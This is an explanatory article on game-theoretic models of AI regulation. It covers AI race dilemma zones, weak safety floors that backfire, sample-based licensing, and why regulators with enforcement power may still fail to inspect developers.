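# Regulator-centred models of AI governance and the cost of effective oversight

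## What is a regulator-centred model of AI governance?

AI governance is the mix of laws, public bodies, company policies and outside pressures that shapes how companies build and release artificial intelligence systems. In a regulator-centred model, a regulator's rules, inspections and penalties are the main force that makes developers (the companies that build AI systems) act safely. A government writes safety rules, a public body inspects the companies and fines those that break the rules, and the prospect of a fine deters the others. The term covers both policy proposals and the mathematical models that researchers use to study them, because many of each share this design.

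Regulators are one kind of watchdog. A watchdog is anyone who checks developers or regulators and whose findings have consequences, so auditors, insurers, journalists, whistleblowers and users can also be watchdogs. For example, a reporter whose story drives away a company's customers is a watchdog, but a researcher whose alarming findings go unread is not, however good the findings are.

### A developer, a regulator and a user

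Suppose a company is about to sell an AI system that gives medical advice. The company can pay for careful testing and repair, or skip them and save the money. A regulator can pay for inspections that would catch a company that skipped them, or it can publish guidelines and open an office but inspect nobody. The user, in this case a hospital, can adopt the system or not.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a three-population game. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of choices. When the user adopts the AI system, the developer earns revenue. The regulator also gains, because taxes on AI sales may fund it or governments may spend more on regulation as more people use AI, according to *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025). The user gets the full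 benefit from a safe system but only a fraction of it from an unsafe one. This fraction is called the risk factor, and it is negative when the system does net harm. If the user doesn't adopt the system, nobody earns anything, and the developer and regulator lose whatever they spent on safety and checking, respectively.

With some of the values Alalawi and colleagues used, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its system, building safely costs 0.5, and the penalty for getting caught building carelessly is 1.5. A careful developer therefore ends up with 3.5, while a careless one ends up with 4 if the regulator is idle and 2.5 if it is working. Building safely is more profitable only when the regulator enforces the penalty, so a fine that exists in law but is never enforced does not give developers a financial reason to build safely.

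### Who can compel, and who can only look

People commonly group together four different jobs in AI governance. Governments, through a parliament or ministry, make the rules, including what developers owe the public and how large a fine can be. Regulators enforce those rules on particular companies. Evaluators test systems, for instance by asking one to help with a cyberattack and recording how far it gets. Auditors examine the company's conduct, such as who can approve a release or how staff guard the system against theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" in this sense, to mean third-party assessment of safety and security practices across a whole organisation. Only the first two roles carry the power to compel and punish companies. Evaluators and auditors report what they find, and they see only what the developer agrees to show them unless a law obliges it to show more.

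Britain's AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, although it is the body people most often mistake for a regulator. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. The OECD calls it the first government-backed AI safety body in the world and describes its core work as evaluating leading models before and after release. The institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before deployment. It sits inside the Cabinet Office, and its official mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of AI. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members that the institute "is not a regulator" and that developers decide whether to release a system. An unsigned database entry, *UK AI Safety Institute Has No Enforcement Powers*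 (2026), adds that the institute cannot force a company to submit a model, block a release or impose a penalty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) had already argued for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement.

One body can do several of these jobs or hire others to do them. Alalawi and colleagues point out that either a public agency or third-party auditors could inspect source code, training data and training runs. The regulator in a typical formal model combines an evaluator's skill, an auditor's access and the power to fine. The British institute has the skill and some of the access, but it cannot impose fines.

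### The case for a central enforcer

A developer knows far more about its own system than any outsider does, but a regulator with the right statute can demand information that a customer or journalist can only request. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) depends heavily on this access in its analysis of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from an AI system that has already learned from it. The paper describes a game between an operator, who may not remove the data, and an auditor, who may check. The auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the operator's model and the share of data that has to be removed. The paper justifies this assumption on legal grounds, since registries under the European Union's AI Act supply the first fact and investigative powers under its data protection law supply the second. A private watchdog would start without either piece of information. Alalawi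 and colleagues add that a public regulator could monitor the size of training runs, and that computing hardware is easier to track than software because it is physical.

The power to punish matters for a similar reason. Bad publicity hurts a developer only if its customers notice, care, and can switch to another developer, while a fine works whether or not customers leave.

Competition also makes voluntary safety commitments hard to keep. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race over a set number of steps. A participant who follows safety procedures pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1, while one who ignores them pays nothing and moves faster. At a speed of 1.5, the careless participant finishes a 100-step race in the time the careful one needs for 67 steps. Some participants start out safe but abandon safety once they see a rival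 cutting corners, which Han and colleagues regard as realistic for companies and countries that fear falling behind. In such a race, a voluntary promise puts the company that keeps it at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage, but no single company can impose one.

The rule has to be enforced on every developer, though. If the regulator checks only some of them, the honest ones bear the burden of safety and their rivals don't, which is roughly where they started. A shared rule can also be wrong for everyone it covers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of modelling, warns against both a laissez-faire approach and over-regulation, which means forcing caution where society loses more from it than it gains in prevented harm.

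Supporters of central enforcement can point to cars and medical devices, dangerous products that governments already regulate. Alalawi and colleagues cite both. These precedents are decent evidence that the arrangement can work, but they don't show whether inspecting an AI developer is anything like as cheap as testing brakes.

### What the case takes for granted

The argument so far holds only if checking is affordable and the regulator is able and willing to do it. Authors often leave these conditions unstated, and Tsoy (2026) deserves credit for stating the assumption openly in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy studies a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it, and asks how safety rules would affect their investments. The analysis of regulation opens with "We assume perfect enforcement of regulations". It assumes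 that a well-designed audit exists, that the fines are large enough, and that the regulator pays a fixed administrative cost, which plays no further part in the analysis. Tsoy then argues that subsidies for safety need extra public money, while auditing and fines do not. Assuming perfect enforcement is a reasonable shortcut in a paper about market incentives, and Tsoy lists it among the limitations. But anyone who uses the conclusion in a budget debate is also assuming that inspection is nearly free.

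Other models leave out the inspector in different ways. In Han and colleagues' race model, a careless participant has a fixed probability of being caught at each step and forfeits that step's payoff if caught. Nobody in the model does the catching or pays for it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats regulation as part of the rules of the game, so unsafe development is penalised automatically.

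A regulator's ability to carry out oversight depends on its capacity, meaning its staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers. These are poor substitutes for one another. The AI Security Institute has money and technical staff but is short of capacity because it has no legal powers, and an agency with sweeping powers but only a handful of inspectors would be short of capacity too. Money alone may not buy expertise, either. Alalawi and colleagues note that testing the most advanced systems takes large amounts of computing hardware and people with rare skills, and that public bodies have to compete for both with the developers they want to assess.

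Motive is the easiest of these to overlook, since people tend to think of regulators as serving the public interest. Balabanova and colleagues instead assume that governments and regulators are self-interested agents who make strategic decisions. Alalawi and colleagues observe that a government that hands enforcement to private audit firms creates a principal-agent problem, because the firms pursue their own profits and their interests can differ from the government's. Public agencies aren't exempt, since an agency's head may prefer to avoid a lawsuit against a rich company, and a larger budget won't necessarily change that.

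### Two costs with one name

Complaints about "the cost of regulation" are usually about the compliance cost, which modellers write as c_P. This is what a developer spends to build safely rather than unsafely. The cost of effective oversight, c_R, is what a regulator spends to detect unsafe development reliably, over and above what it would spend on oversight in name only. It excludes expenses such as rent and a press office, which an agency pays for whether or not it inspects anyone, because only the extra expense of effective oversight gives a regulator a reason to leave the job undone.

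The regulator's cost of oversight, c_R, and the developer's cost of compliance, c_P, can vary independently. Alalawi and colleagues ran simulations with c_R at 0.5 and again at 5, keeping c_P at 0.5 throughout, so the regulator's cost rose tenfold while the developer's stayed the same. Raising one cost can also lower the other. A rule that makes developers keep detailed logs of their training runs raises c_P and probably lowers c_R, since inspectors have less to reconstruct. A law that makes developers pay for oversight services, an option Alalawi and colleagues mention, shifts the cost of oversight to developers without reducing it.

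*Governing AI Forgetting* models the auditor's and the operator's incentives separately. The auditor weighs expected fine revenue against auditing costs, with some credit for better compliance. The operator weighs the fine and the damage that corrective unlearning does to the model's performance. Much public argument about AI rules would be easier to follow if it made the same separation, because "too expensive" can mean that companies will suffer or that nobody will check, which are very different objections.

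### Copying what pays

Many of these models use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when players mostly copy whoever is doing well. In ordinary game theory, players instead choose a strategy by thinking through everyone else's options.

In a small population it works like this. Pick a developer at random, call it A, and let it look at another developer, B. The modeller compares their average payoffs, f_A and f_B, and lets A copy B with probability

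p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

β sets how strongly success influences which strategies players copy. At zero, the chance of copying is 50 per cent regardless of success. If A averages 2.5 and B averages 3.5, A has about a 52 per cent chance of copying B when β is 0.1 (the value Alalawi and colleagues used) and over 99 per cent when β is 5. Even a two-point bias adds up over thousands of comparisons. Players also occasionally switch at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

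For very large populations, modellers replace the individual encounters with the replicator equation. If x is the share of developers who build safely, its rate of change is x(1 − x) multiplied by the average payoff from building safely minus the average payoff from building unsafely. The share therefore grows when safe building has the higher payoff and shrinks when it has the lower one. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everybody or nobody builds safely, because developers then have no one with a different strategy to copy.

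A stable state is a mix of strategies to which a population returns after a small disturbance. In a country where everyone drives on the left, for example, a few drivers who try the right soon regret it, and the old pattern returns. A population can be stuck in a stable state that all its members dislike. Some populations never settle into a stable state. If most people play rock, paper does well and spreads, then scissors does, and then rock again. This cycle can go on indefinitely, even if everyone acts sensibly.

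The main reason for using such methods on AI regulation is that there is little data. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that data on the AI race were not easy to access. In 2025, Balabanova and colleagues said the same about regulatory mechanisms, and added that waiting for the data is no solution because the technology may have changed by the time they arrive. Evolutionary models also assume less about their players, who only have to see who is ahead and imitate them. By contrast, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a recent two-player model of a regulator and a model provider, assumes that providers respond rationally to expected outcomes.

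Imitation seems plausible for users, but less so for a developer with many lawyers and analysts. It is hard to apply to regulators, because Alalawi and colleagues simulate 100 of them copying one another, while most countries have one or a few. The simulated regulators are probably best read as agencies in different countries, or competing private auditors, that adopt each other's habits.

A more serious limit is that the modellers chose their numbers rather than measuring them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets the cost of safety at 1, the benefit of an intermediate advance at 4 and the prize for winning at 10,000, none of them in a real currency. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, "low" regulation cost means an eighth of what the regulator gains from adoption, and "high" means one and a quarter times that gain. Neither figure comes from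 an agency's accounts. Such a model can show what follows if checking costs a regulator more than it gets back, but not whether checking does cost that much. Balabanova and colleagues and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) both had AI language models play the parts of regulator, developer and user. This is an unusual test of the reasoning, but Balabanova and colleagues gave these players the same invented payoffs. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still found few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation, and called for models that draw on experiments and data.

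Modellers also disagree about who should oversee developers, and therefore about who pays for that oversight. The table includes two alternatives to a public inspector. In regulatory markets, government sets safety targets and developers must buy oversight from licensed private bodies. In media models, journalists, academics and other commentators inform users.

| Type of model | Who watches | Who bears the cost of watching |
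|---|---|---|
| Enforcement taken as given (Tsoy; the race model of Han and colleagues) | A regulator in the background, or no one in particular | No player; at most a fixed sum outside the game |
| Regulator as a player (Alalawi and colleagues) | The regulator | The regulator |
| Compliance audit (*Governing AI Forgetting*) | An auditor with legal powers | The auditor, who sets it against fines |
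| Regulatory market | Licensed private bodies | Developers, through the fees they pay |
| Media model (Balabanova and colleagues) | The commentariat, alongside a regulator | Commentators for their investigations, the regulator for its own checks |
| User monitoring (Bashir and colleagues) | Users, with penalties taken as given | Users, each time they check |

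## If oversight cost nothing, would regulation be enough?

Several of the models described so far include no inspector, so inspection in them costs nothing. They are useless for setting an agency's budget but are a good test of regulation itself, because any problem that appears in them would remain even if oversight were free and perfect. Quite a few problems appear, most of them caused by what the regulator doesn't know.

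### The dilemma zone

In the race model of Han and colleagues, the first of two developers to complete W steps wins a prize, B. A careless developer moves at speed s instead of 1, but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Each step also yields a small market benefit. When the prize is large relative to the length of the race, this benefit and the cost of safety hardly matter, so the derivation omits them.

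The payoffs are averages per step:

- If both developers are careful, they finish together after W steps and share the prize, so each earns B/2W.
- If both are careless, they also share the prize, but they finish in W/s steps and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. Each earns (1 − p_r)sB/2W.
- If a careless developer races a careful one, it takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p_r)sB/W. The careful one gets next to nothing.

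Developers as a group do better with caution when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Cancelling the common terms leaves 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether caution spreads is a separate matter. Among players who imitate success, a strategy tends to take over if it earns more than its rival against an even mix of the two, a property called risk dominance. Adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of opponent, caution wins when B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to

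p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off with caution but competition favours carelessness. For s = 1.5, it runs from a risk of about 33 per cent to about 78 per cent. (Two captions in the paper's supplement reverse the ends of the interval, but the derivation is right.) The compliance zone lies above this range, where the danger is high enough to make developers careful without any rule. The innovation zone lies below it, where carelessness both spreads and yields the highest payoff.

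With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and s = 1.5, the payoffs per step come out like this:

| Risk of disaster | Each of two careful developers | Each of two careless developers | Careless developer against a careful one | Better for both | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Caution | Carelessness |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Caution | Carelessness |
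| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Caution | Caution |

At a risk of 60 per cent, a developer whose rival is careful earns 60 by cutting corners and 50 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the developer earns 30 by doing the same and almost nothing by being careful. Each developer therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but when both do so they earn 30 each instead of the 50 each they would earn by being careful.

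At 70 per cent the trap is milder. A developer surrounded by careful rivals would get 45 by turning careless, less than the 50 it gets by staying careful. Carelessness still does better in an evenly mixed population, where it averages about 34 and caution averages 25. Under the same payoffs, the milder trap begins at a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67 per cent here. Below that level a regulator has to keep enforcing for as long as the race lasts. Above it, if firm enforcement once gets every developer to be careful, they might stay careful without it for some time.

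More competitors make the problem worse. With N developers, the upper end of the dilemma zone becomes 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, moving from two developers to five raises the upper end from 78 to 94 per cent, while the lower end stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

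### Catching everyone is not the same as deterring anyone

The only regulation in the race model is the chance of being caught at each step, and that chance appears in neither of the two inequalities. Even if careless developers were certain to be caught at every step, the dilemma zone would stay the same, because a developer who is caught loses only that step's market benefit and still collects the prize.

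In the example above, at a risk of 60 per cent, caution would take over only if a careless developer lost more than 20 per step. With the paper's usual market benefit of 4 per step, a developer who is found out loses at most 2.4. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer who is found out loses the market benefit of all later steps too, but this changed nothing in a short race. Free detection therefore does little unless the penalty is large enough to matter relative to the prize, which for a leading AI company could be a very large sum.

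### When caution costs more than it saves

At a risk of 20 per cent, two careless developers each earn 60 per step, while two careful ones each earn 50. A regulator that forces both to be careful is over-regulating, because it makes both worse off. A perfectly efficient regulator with no budget constraint would enforce this harmful rule most effectively.

The result is correct within the model, but it depends on two choices about what to count. One is that payoffs are averages per step. Over a whole race, two careless developers can never expect more than two careful ones, since they share the same prize and might lose it. They average more per step only because they finish sooner, so the model in effect assumes they could use each year saved to win something else, which is reasonable for a company but debatable for a society.

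The other choice, to define "social welfare" as the average payoff of the developers, is more serious. Han and colleagues did study disasters that also hurt the careful rival, and found that the boundaries don't move in a short race, since the careful loser had almost nothing left to lose. But the model leaves out users and bystanders. In the 20 per cent case, carelessness gains each developer 10 per step. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 50 per developer per step, the expected harm would exceed that gain and caution would be better. Outsiders probably have little at stake in a system that recommends films, but the innovation zone might not exist for a system that could help someone attack a power grid.

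In long races, where the prize is so distant that only the benefits at each step count, developers can be more careful than is profitable for them as a group. Suppose a step is worth 4, safety costs 1 and nobody is monitoring. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones only if the risk is above 50 per cent. But caution spreads once the risk passes 25 per cent, because some developers drop their precautions when a rival does, so a cheat gains an advantage over them for only one step. Between 25 and 50 per cent, where developers are already too careful, extra monitoring does harm even if it is free, and Han and colleagues find that reducing it raises average payoffs.

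Even if inspection cost nothing, a regulator would still have the difficulty of finding out the risk of disaster, the speed gained by cutting corners and roughly how long the race will last. Han and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can't predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, by which time it is hard to control.

### Promises that a developer may decline to make

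Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a policy that works without anyone knowing the risk in advance. They began with a sanction that slows down all careless developers. Cutting a careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, for example, makes it fall behind its careful rivals. This suppresses carelessness in the dilemma zone, as intended, but also in much of the innovation zone. A lighter sanction reduces this over-regulation but is less effective where regulation is needed.

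Their alternative is to let each pair of developers agree, before the race, to act safely. The rival or an outside institution can then sanction a developer who breaks the agreement, but a developer who openly declines to agree may cut corners without punishment. Later work on the race adds private regulators.

Developers have a reason to sign a commitment because those willing to commit act carelessly towards any rival who refuses. If we ignore the small cost of making an agreement, the table shows that at a risk of 60 per cent, two committed developers earn 50 each, while a refuser ends up in a careless race and earns 30, so commitment spreads. At 20 per cent, refusers earn 60 and committed pairs still earn 50, so refusal spreads. Commitments therefore spread when the risk is high enough to make caution worthwhile and die out otherwise, although nobody has measured that risk.

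That leaves the cheats, who sign and then cut corners. Rivals can deal with them if punishing a cheat slows the punisher much less than the cheat, for instance if a developer gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 off the cheat's. If it has to give up as much speed as it takes away, some cheats remain. Han and colleagues find that the scheme also works when an institution does the punishing, and they present it as a good solution across all the short races they considered.

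Voluntary but binding commitments are an attractive idea, and they correct a common assumption that rules must be either compulsory or ineffective. Participants choose whether to commit, but unlike with an ordinary corporate pledge, the institution sanctions those who break their commitments. However, the scheme relies heavily on the institution sanctioning cheats at no cost to itself, and the paper leaves the problem of minimising the institution's costs to future work.

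The pairing of rivals is also hard to apply to the AI industry. In the model, a developer can be careful in its race with one rival and careless in its race with another, but an actual company builds one system and races everyone with it. If four companies commit and a fifth refuses, the four must either drop their precautions altogether or watch the fifth pull ahead. Han and colleagues say their race extends easily to many players, but they leave agreements among many players to later research. And because the scheme does not punish a developer that openly refuses to commit, it protects bystanders only where developers themselves would lose enough from a disaster.

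### A weak standard on the wrong company

Each developer in the race builds a whole product, but in practice one company often builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for hospitals or law firms, so a legislature has to decide which of them to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum standard can make the final product less safe, even if every company obeys it.

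In Laufer and colleagues' model, a generalist company moves first and a specialist moves second. Before they start, the regulator sets a safety floor for one or both of them. Each company can invest in performance and safety, and they then share the revenue, which grows with the quality of the finished product. Laufer and colleagues describe strict penalties for non-compliance, but their mathematics treats the floor as a hard constraint, so a company must either meet it or withdraw from the market. The model has no inspections, missed violations or enforcement costs, so evasion can't explain anything that goes wrong.

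The effect is easiest to see in the simpler version that Laufer and colleagues began with, where safety is the only thing to invest in. The generalist brings the product to safety level β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². Revenue equals β₁. Laufer and colleagues consider many ways of dividing it, but in this example the two split it equally.

Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the cost of adding more exceeds its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The generalist adds 0.25 for the same reason, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

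Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the market reaches without regulation. The final safety level then falls to 0.49, because the generalist can now stop contributing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Meeting it costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it goes ahead for a profit of 0.0049. The generalist gets 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its old profit of 0.1875.

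That drop is small, but lower floors do more damage. The generalist prefers to contribute nothing as soon as half the floor is worth more than 0.1875, which is the case for any floor above 0.375. A floor just above that level would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Working through the formulas for several rules gives the following results:

| Floor on the generalist | Floor on the specialist | Generalist contributes | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
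|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | No higher than the generalist's | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor at or above the level the market already reaches can't backfire, because companies that meet it are at least as safe as before. A floor on the generalist alone can't backfire either. Regulating both companies doesn't always prevent backfiring, since two weak floors can still leave the generalist room to cut back. In this example, it is enough to hold the generalist to the 0.25 it would have contributed anyway.

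A strong floor on the specialist alone raises safety to 1.00 in the table, but the generalist takes all the profit. With floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. They could not have reached this outcome through a non-binding agreement. Once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5, leaving the generalist with 0.125. The generalist can foresee this, so it would not have contributed. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why some companies ask for regulation. Floors can also be too high. With an equal split and no floor on the generalist, the companies can't both break even if the specialist's floor is above 2, so the product never reaches the market.

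Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring can happen beyond this example. When the model also includes performance, and costs rise with the square of the investment, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever each company would have invested in both performance and safety without regulation. In simulations, letting the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue didn't prevent this.

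The proofs cover one generalist and one specialist, with no competitors on either side. A generalist whose rivals advertise safer models would be more reluctant to contribute nothing. The proofs also treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software firm can add checks on medical advice, but it may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model that someone else trained. In that case the generalist's cutback would do more harm than the proofs imply. Still, the conditions under which regulation backfires are fairly ordinary. A law that makes existing common practice the minimum, and applies only to companies that sell to the public, would fit them well. To avoid the mistake, the regulator has to know what safety level the market would reach without a rule, and it can't observe that once the rule is in force.

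### Rules that a sample can enforce

A regulator that has chosen the right standard and the right company still has to find out who complies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* considers a regulator that can judge an AI system only by its behaviour on a finite sample of cases. Chance can make a bad system pass or a good one fail, and the provider knows far more about the system than the regulator does. The paper examines when such a regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in.

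The proposed method makes providers sort themselves. Each pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu, and the licence sets how much the provider may charge depending on how its system performs on the sample. The menu works if a non-compliant provider can't expect to recover the fee from any licence, and a compliant provider can expect to profit from at least one.

Suppose a system must answer more than 90 per cent of cases correctly. The regulator charges a fee of 90 and tests the system on one random case. If the answer is right, the provider may earn 100, and if it is wrong, the provider earns nothing. A provider whose system is right 95 per cent of the time expects to earn 95, so it enters. One whose system is right 85 per cent of the time expects to earn 85, so it stays away. The regulator couldn't reliably distinguish these systems with a single test, since the worse one would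 usually pass. But it doesn't need to, because the providers know their own success rates and act on them.

Not every rule can work like this. The central theorem of *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* is that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is closed and convex. "Convex" means that if two systems both break the rule, any random mixture of them breaks it too. "Closed" means that if a series of systems that break the rule gets ever closer to some limit, the limit also breaks it. When the rule is a minimum score, convexity means that a mixture can never score higher than the better of the systems in it.

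A minimum for average accuracy satisfies both conditions, but a minimum for the worst-served group does not. For example, a regulator might require a medical system to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for younger patients and also for older ones. System A is right 95 per cent of the time for the young and 65 per cent for the old, and system B is the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each patient to A or B at random, with equal probability, is right 80 per cent of the time for both groups and passes without having improved either system.

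The mixture meets the standard, but the regulator can't admit it without also admitting A or B. A half-and-half mixture's expected earnings from a licence are the average of A's and B's, so if the fee exceeds the expected earnings of both A and B, it also exceeds the mixture's. The regulator must therefore admit a system that fails the standard or exclude one that passes.

Checklists have the same weakness, which is a problem because regulators like them. A provider fails a checklist if it fails any item. Each item may be enforceable on its own, but the set of systems that fail at least one is usually not convex. The cautious solution is to treat every mixture of failing systems as a failure too, which keeps out the bad systems but also some good ones. In the medical example, the two accuracy figures would have to add up to more than 175, so the regulator would reject a system that was 85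 per cent accurate for both groups, ten points above the official standard. This is over-regulation again, but caused by the shape of the rule rather than a mistake about risk.

The theorem is a useful check on a draft rule, and regulators could apply it before spending anything on inspectors. Its positive half is harder to rely on, because it assumes that providers know their systems' true success rates and care only about average profit. It also assumes that a system behaves the same under test as in use, and a developer with a lot at stake might try to make it behave differently. A licence also deters nobody unless someone stops providers from overcharging or selling without one. The paper notes that its guarantees work through incentives and don't physically prevent any provider from releasing a system. Someone with legal powers still has to enforce the licences and find it worthwhile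 to do so.

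## Why would a regulator with the power to punish fail to check?

In the models so far, either nobody bears the cost of inspections or someone carries them out regardless of cost. Alalawi and colleagues instead use a three-population model in which the regulator, like the developer, chooses whichever option has the higher payoff. They find that the regulator's choice is harder to influence than the developer's.

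### What each player earns

Each round of the game involves one user, one developer and one regulator, picked at random from their populations. If the user adopts the system, the developer gets b_P and the regulator gets b_R, while the user gets b_U if the system is safe or εb_U if it is unsafe, where ε is the risk factor. As before, c_P is the cost of compliance and c_R is the cost of effective oversight. If the regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses the penalty u and the regulator bears a further cost, v, for punishing it.

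The last column gives the regulator's payoffs for b_R = 4, c_R = 0.5 and v = 0.5, values that Alalawi and colleagues used.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Checks | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R = 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Idle | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R = 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Checks | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v = 3 |
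| Adopts | Unsafe | Idle | εb_U | b_P | b_R = 4 |
| Refuses | Safe | Checks | 0 | −c_P | −c_R = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Safe | Idle | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Checks | 0 | 0 | −c_R = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the fine reduces the developer's payoff but does not add to the regulator's. The user gets εb_U from an unsafe system even if the regulator catches the developer, so this regulator punishes offenders without keeping their products off the market.

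### Checking at a loss

To find out what a regulator gains by checking, compare each row in which it checks with the row below. If the user refuses the system, or the developer is safe, checking costs the regulator c_R and brings in nothing. If the user adopts an unsafe system, checking costs c_R + v. Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who build safely. A regulator then meets an adopting user and an unsafe developer in a share x(1 − y) of rounds, so its average gain from checking is

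−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

Both terms are negative, so a regulator that doesn't check always gets a higher payoff than one that does. With the values above, a regulator loses 0.5 by checking an industry in which everyone is safe and 1 by checking one in which everyone is unsafe and all users adopt. The loss is greatest where violations are most common, because each one the regulator catches leads to a punishment that lowers its payoff further.

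The penalty u does not appear in this expression, so a legislature could raise it from 1.5 to 1.5 million and checking would still lose the regulator money. This is the baseline model's most important result, and it contradicts the usual instinct to fix weak enforcement with bigger fines.

A developer's average gain from building safely is uxz − c_P, where z is the share of regulators that check. As regulators copy colleagues who don't check, z falls towards zero, the threat of a penalty disappears and developers stop building safely. Users' choices then depend on the risk factor, ε. If ε is positive, an unsafe system is still better than none, and the population settles into a state in which every user adopts, no developer builds safely and no regulator checks. If ε is negative, no user adopts.

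### Paying for catches

Alalawi and colleagues then let the government pay the regulator a reward, b_fo, each time it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. The gain from checking becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

The net catch reward, b_fo − v, is what the regulator keeps after paying for the punishment. Checking can now be profitable, but only if there are enough offenders.

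Suppose every user adopts, so x = 1. Regulators are indifferent between checking and idling when c_R = (1 − y)(b_fo − v), and developers are indifferent between safe and unsafe building when uz = c_P. Neither side gains by switching if

y = 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v) and z = c_P/u.

With c_R = 0.5, b_fo − v = 1.5, c_P = 0.5 and u = 1.5, two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators check. The regulator's costs determine how developers behave because they affect when checking is worthwhile. A check costs 0.5 and catching an unsafe developer brings in 1.5, so a check covers its cost only if at least one developer in three is unsafe. If the unsafe share falls below a third, regulators check less and the share grows again.

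Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter for safety:

| Change | Safe developers | Regulators that check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| Cost of oversight doubles, to 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Cost of oversight triples, to 1.5 | 0% | No gain from checking |
| Penalty doubles, to 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Compliance cost halves, to 0.25 | 67% | 17% |
| Net catch reward doubles, to 3 | 83% | 33% |

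When oversight costs 1.5, a check breaks even only if every developer is unsafe, so safe building disappears. Doubling the penalty, or halving the cost of safe building with a subsidy, halves the amount of checking but doesn't change the share of developers who are safe. Only the regulator's own costs and rewards change that share.

A higher penalty still has some value, since it gives the public the same level of safety for half the inspection budget. The penalty u must also exceed the compliance cost c_P. If it doesn't, and regulators profit from catching violations, Alalawi and colleagues find a stable state in which regulators always check and developers never comply, because paying the fine is cheaper than building safely. Raising the penalty past c_P therefore increases safety, but raising it further doesn't.

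The reward also has to keep up with the cost of oversight. When Alalawi and colleagues set that cost, c_R, at 5 in simulations with 100 players of each kind, unsafe building without checks remained the usual outcome even as they increased the reward. At that cost, a regulator would need to earn more than 5 per catch, compared with the 4 it earns when a user adopts.

The model can also describe regulators who want to protect the public rather than earn rewards, as many real inspectors may. Suppose a check stops an unsafe system from doing harm, and the regulator values preventing that harm at h. Its gain from checking is then −c_R + x(1 − y)(h − v), which is the reward formula with h in place of b_fo. A conscientious regulator with a limited budget therefore behaves much like one that works for rewards. When most developers comply, it reasonably concludes that its inspectors would do more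 good elsewhere. This makes the result more worrying, since it doesn't depend on regulators being lazy or corrupt.

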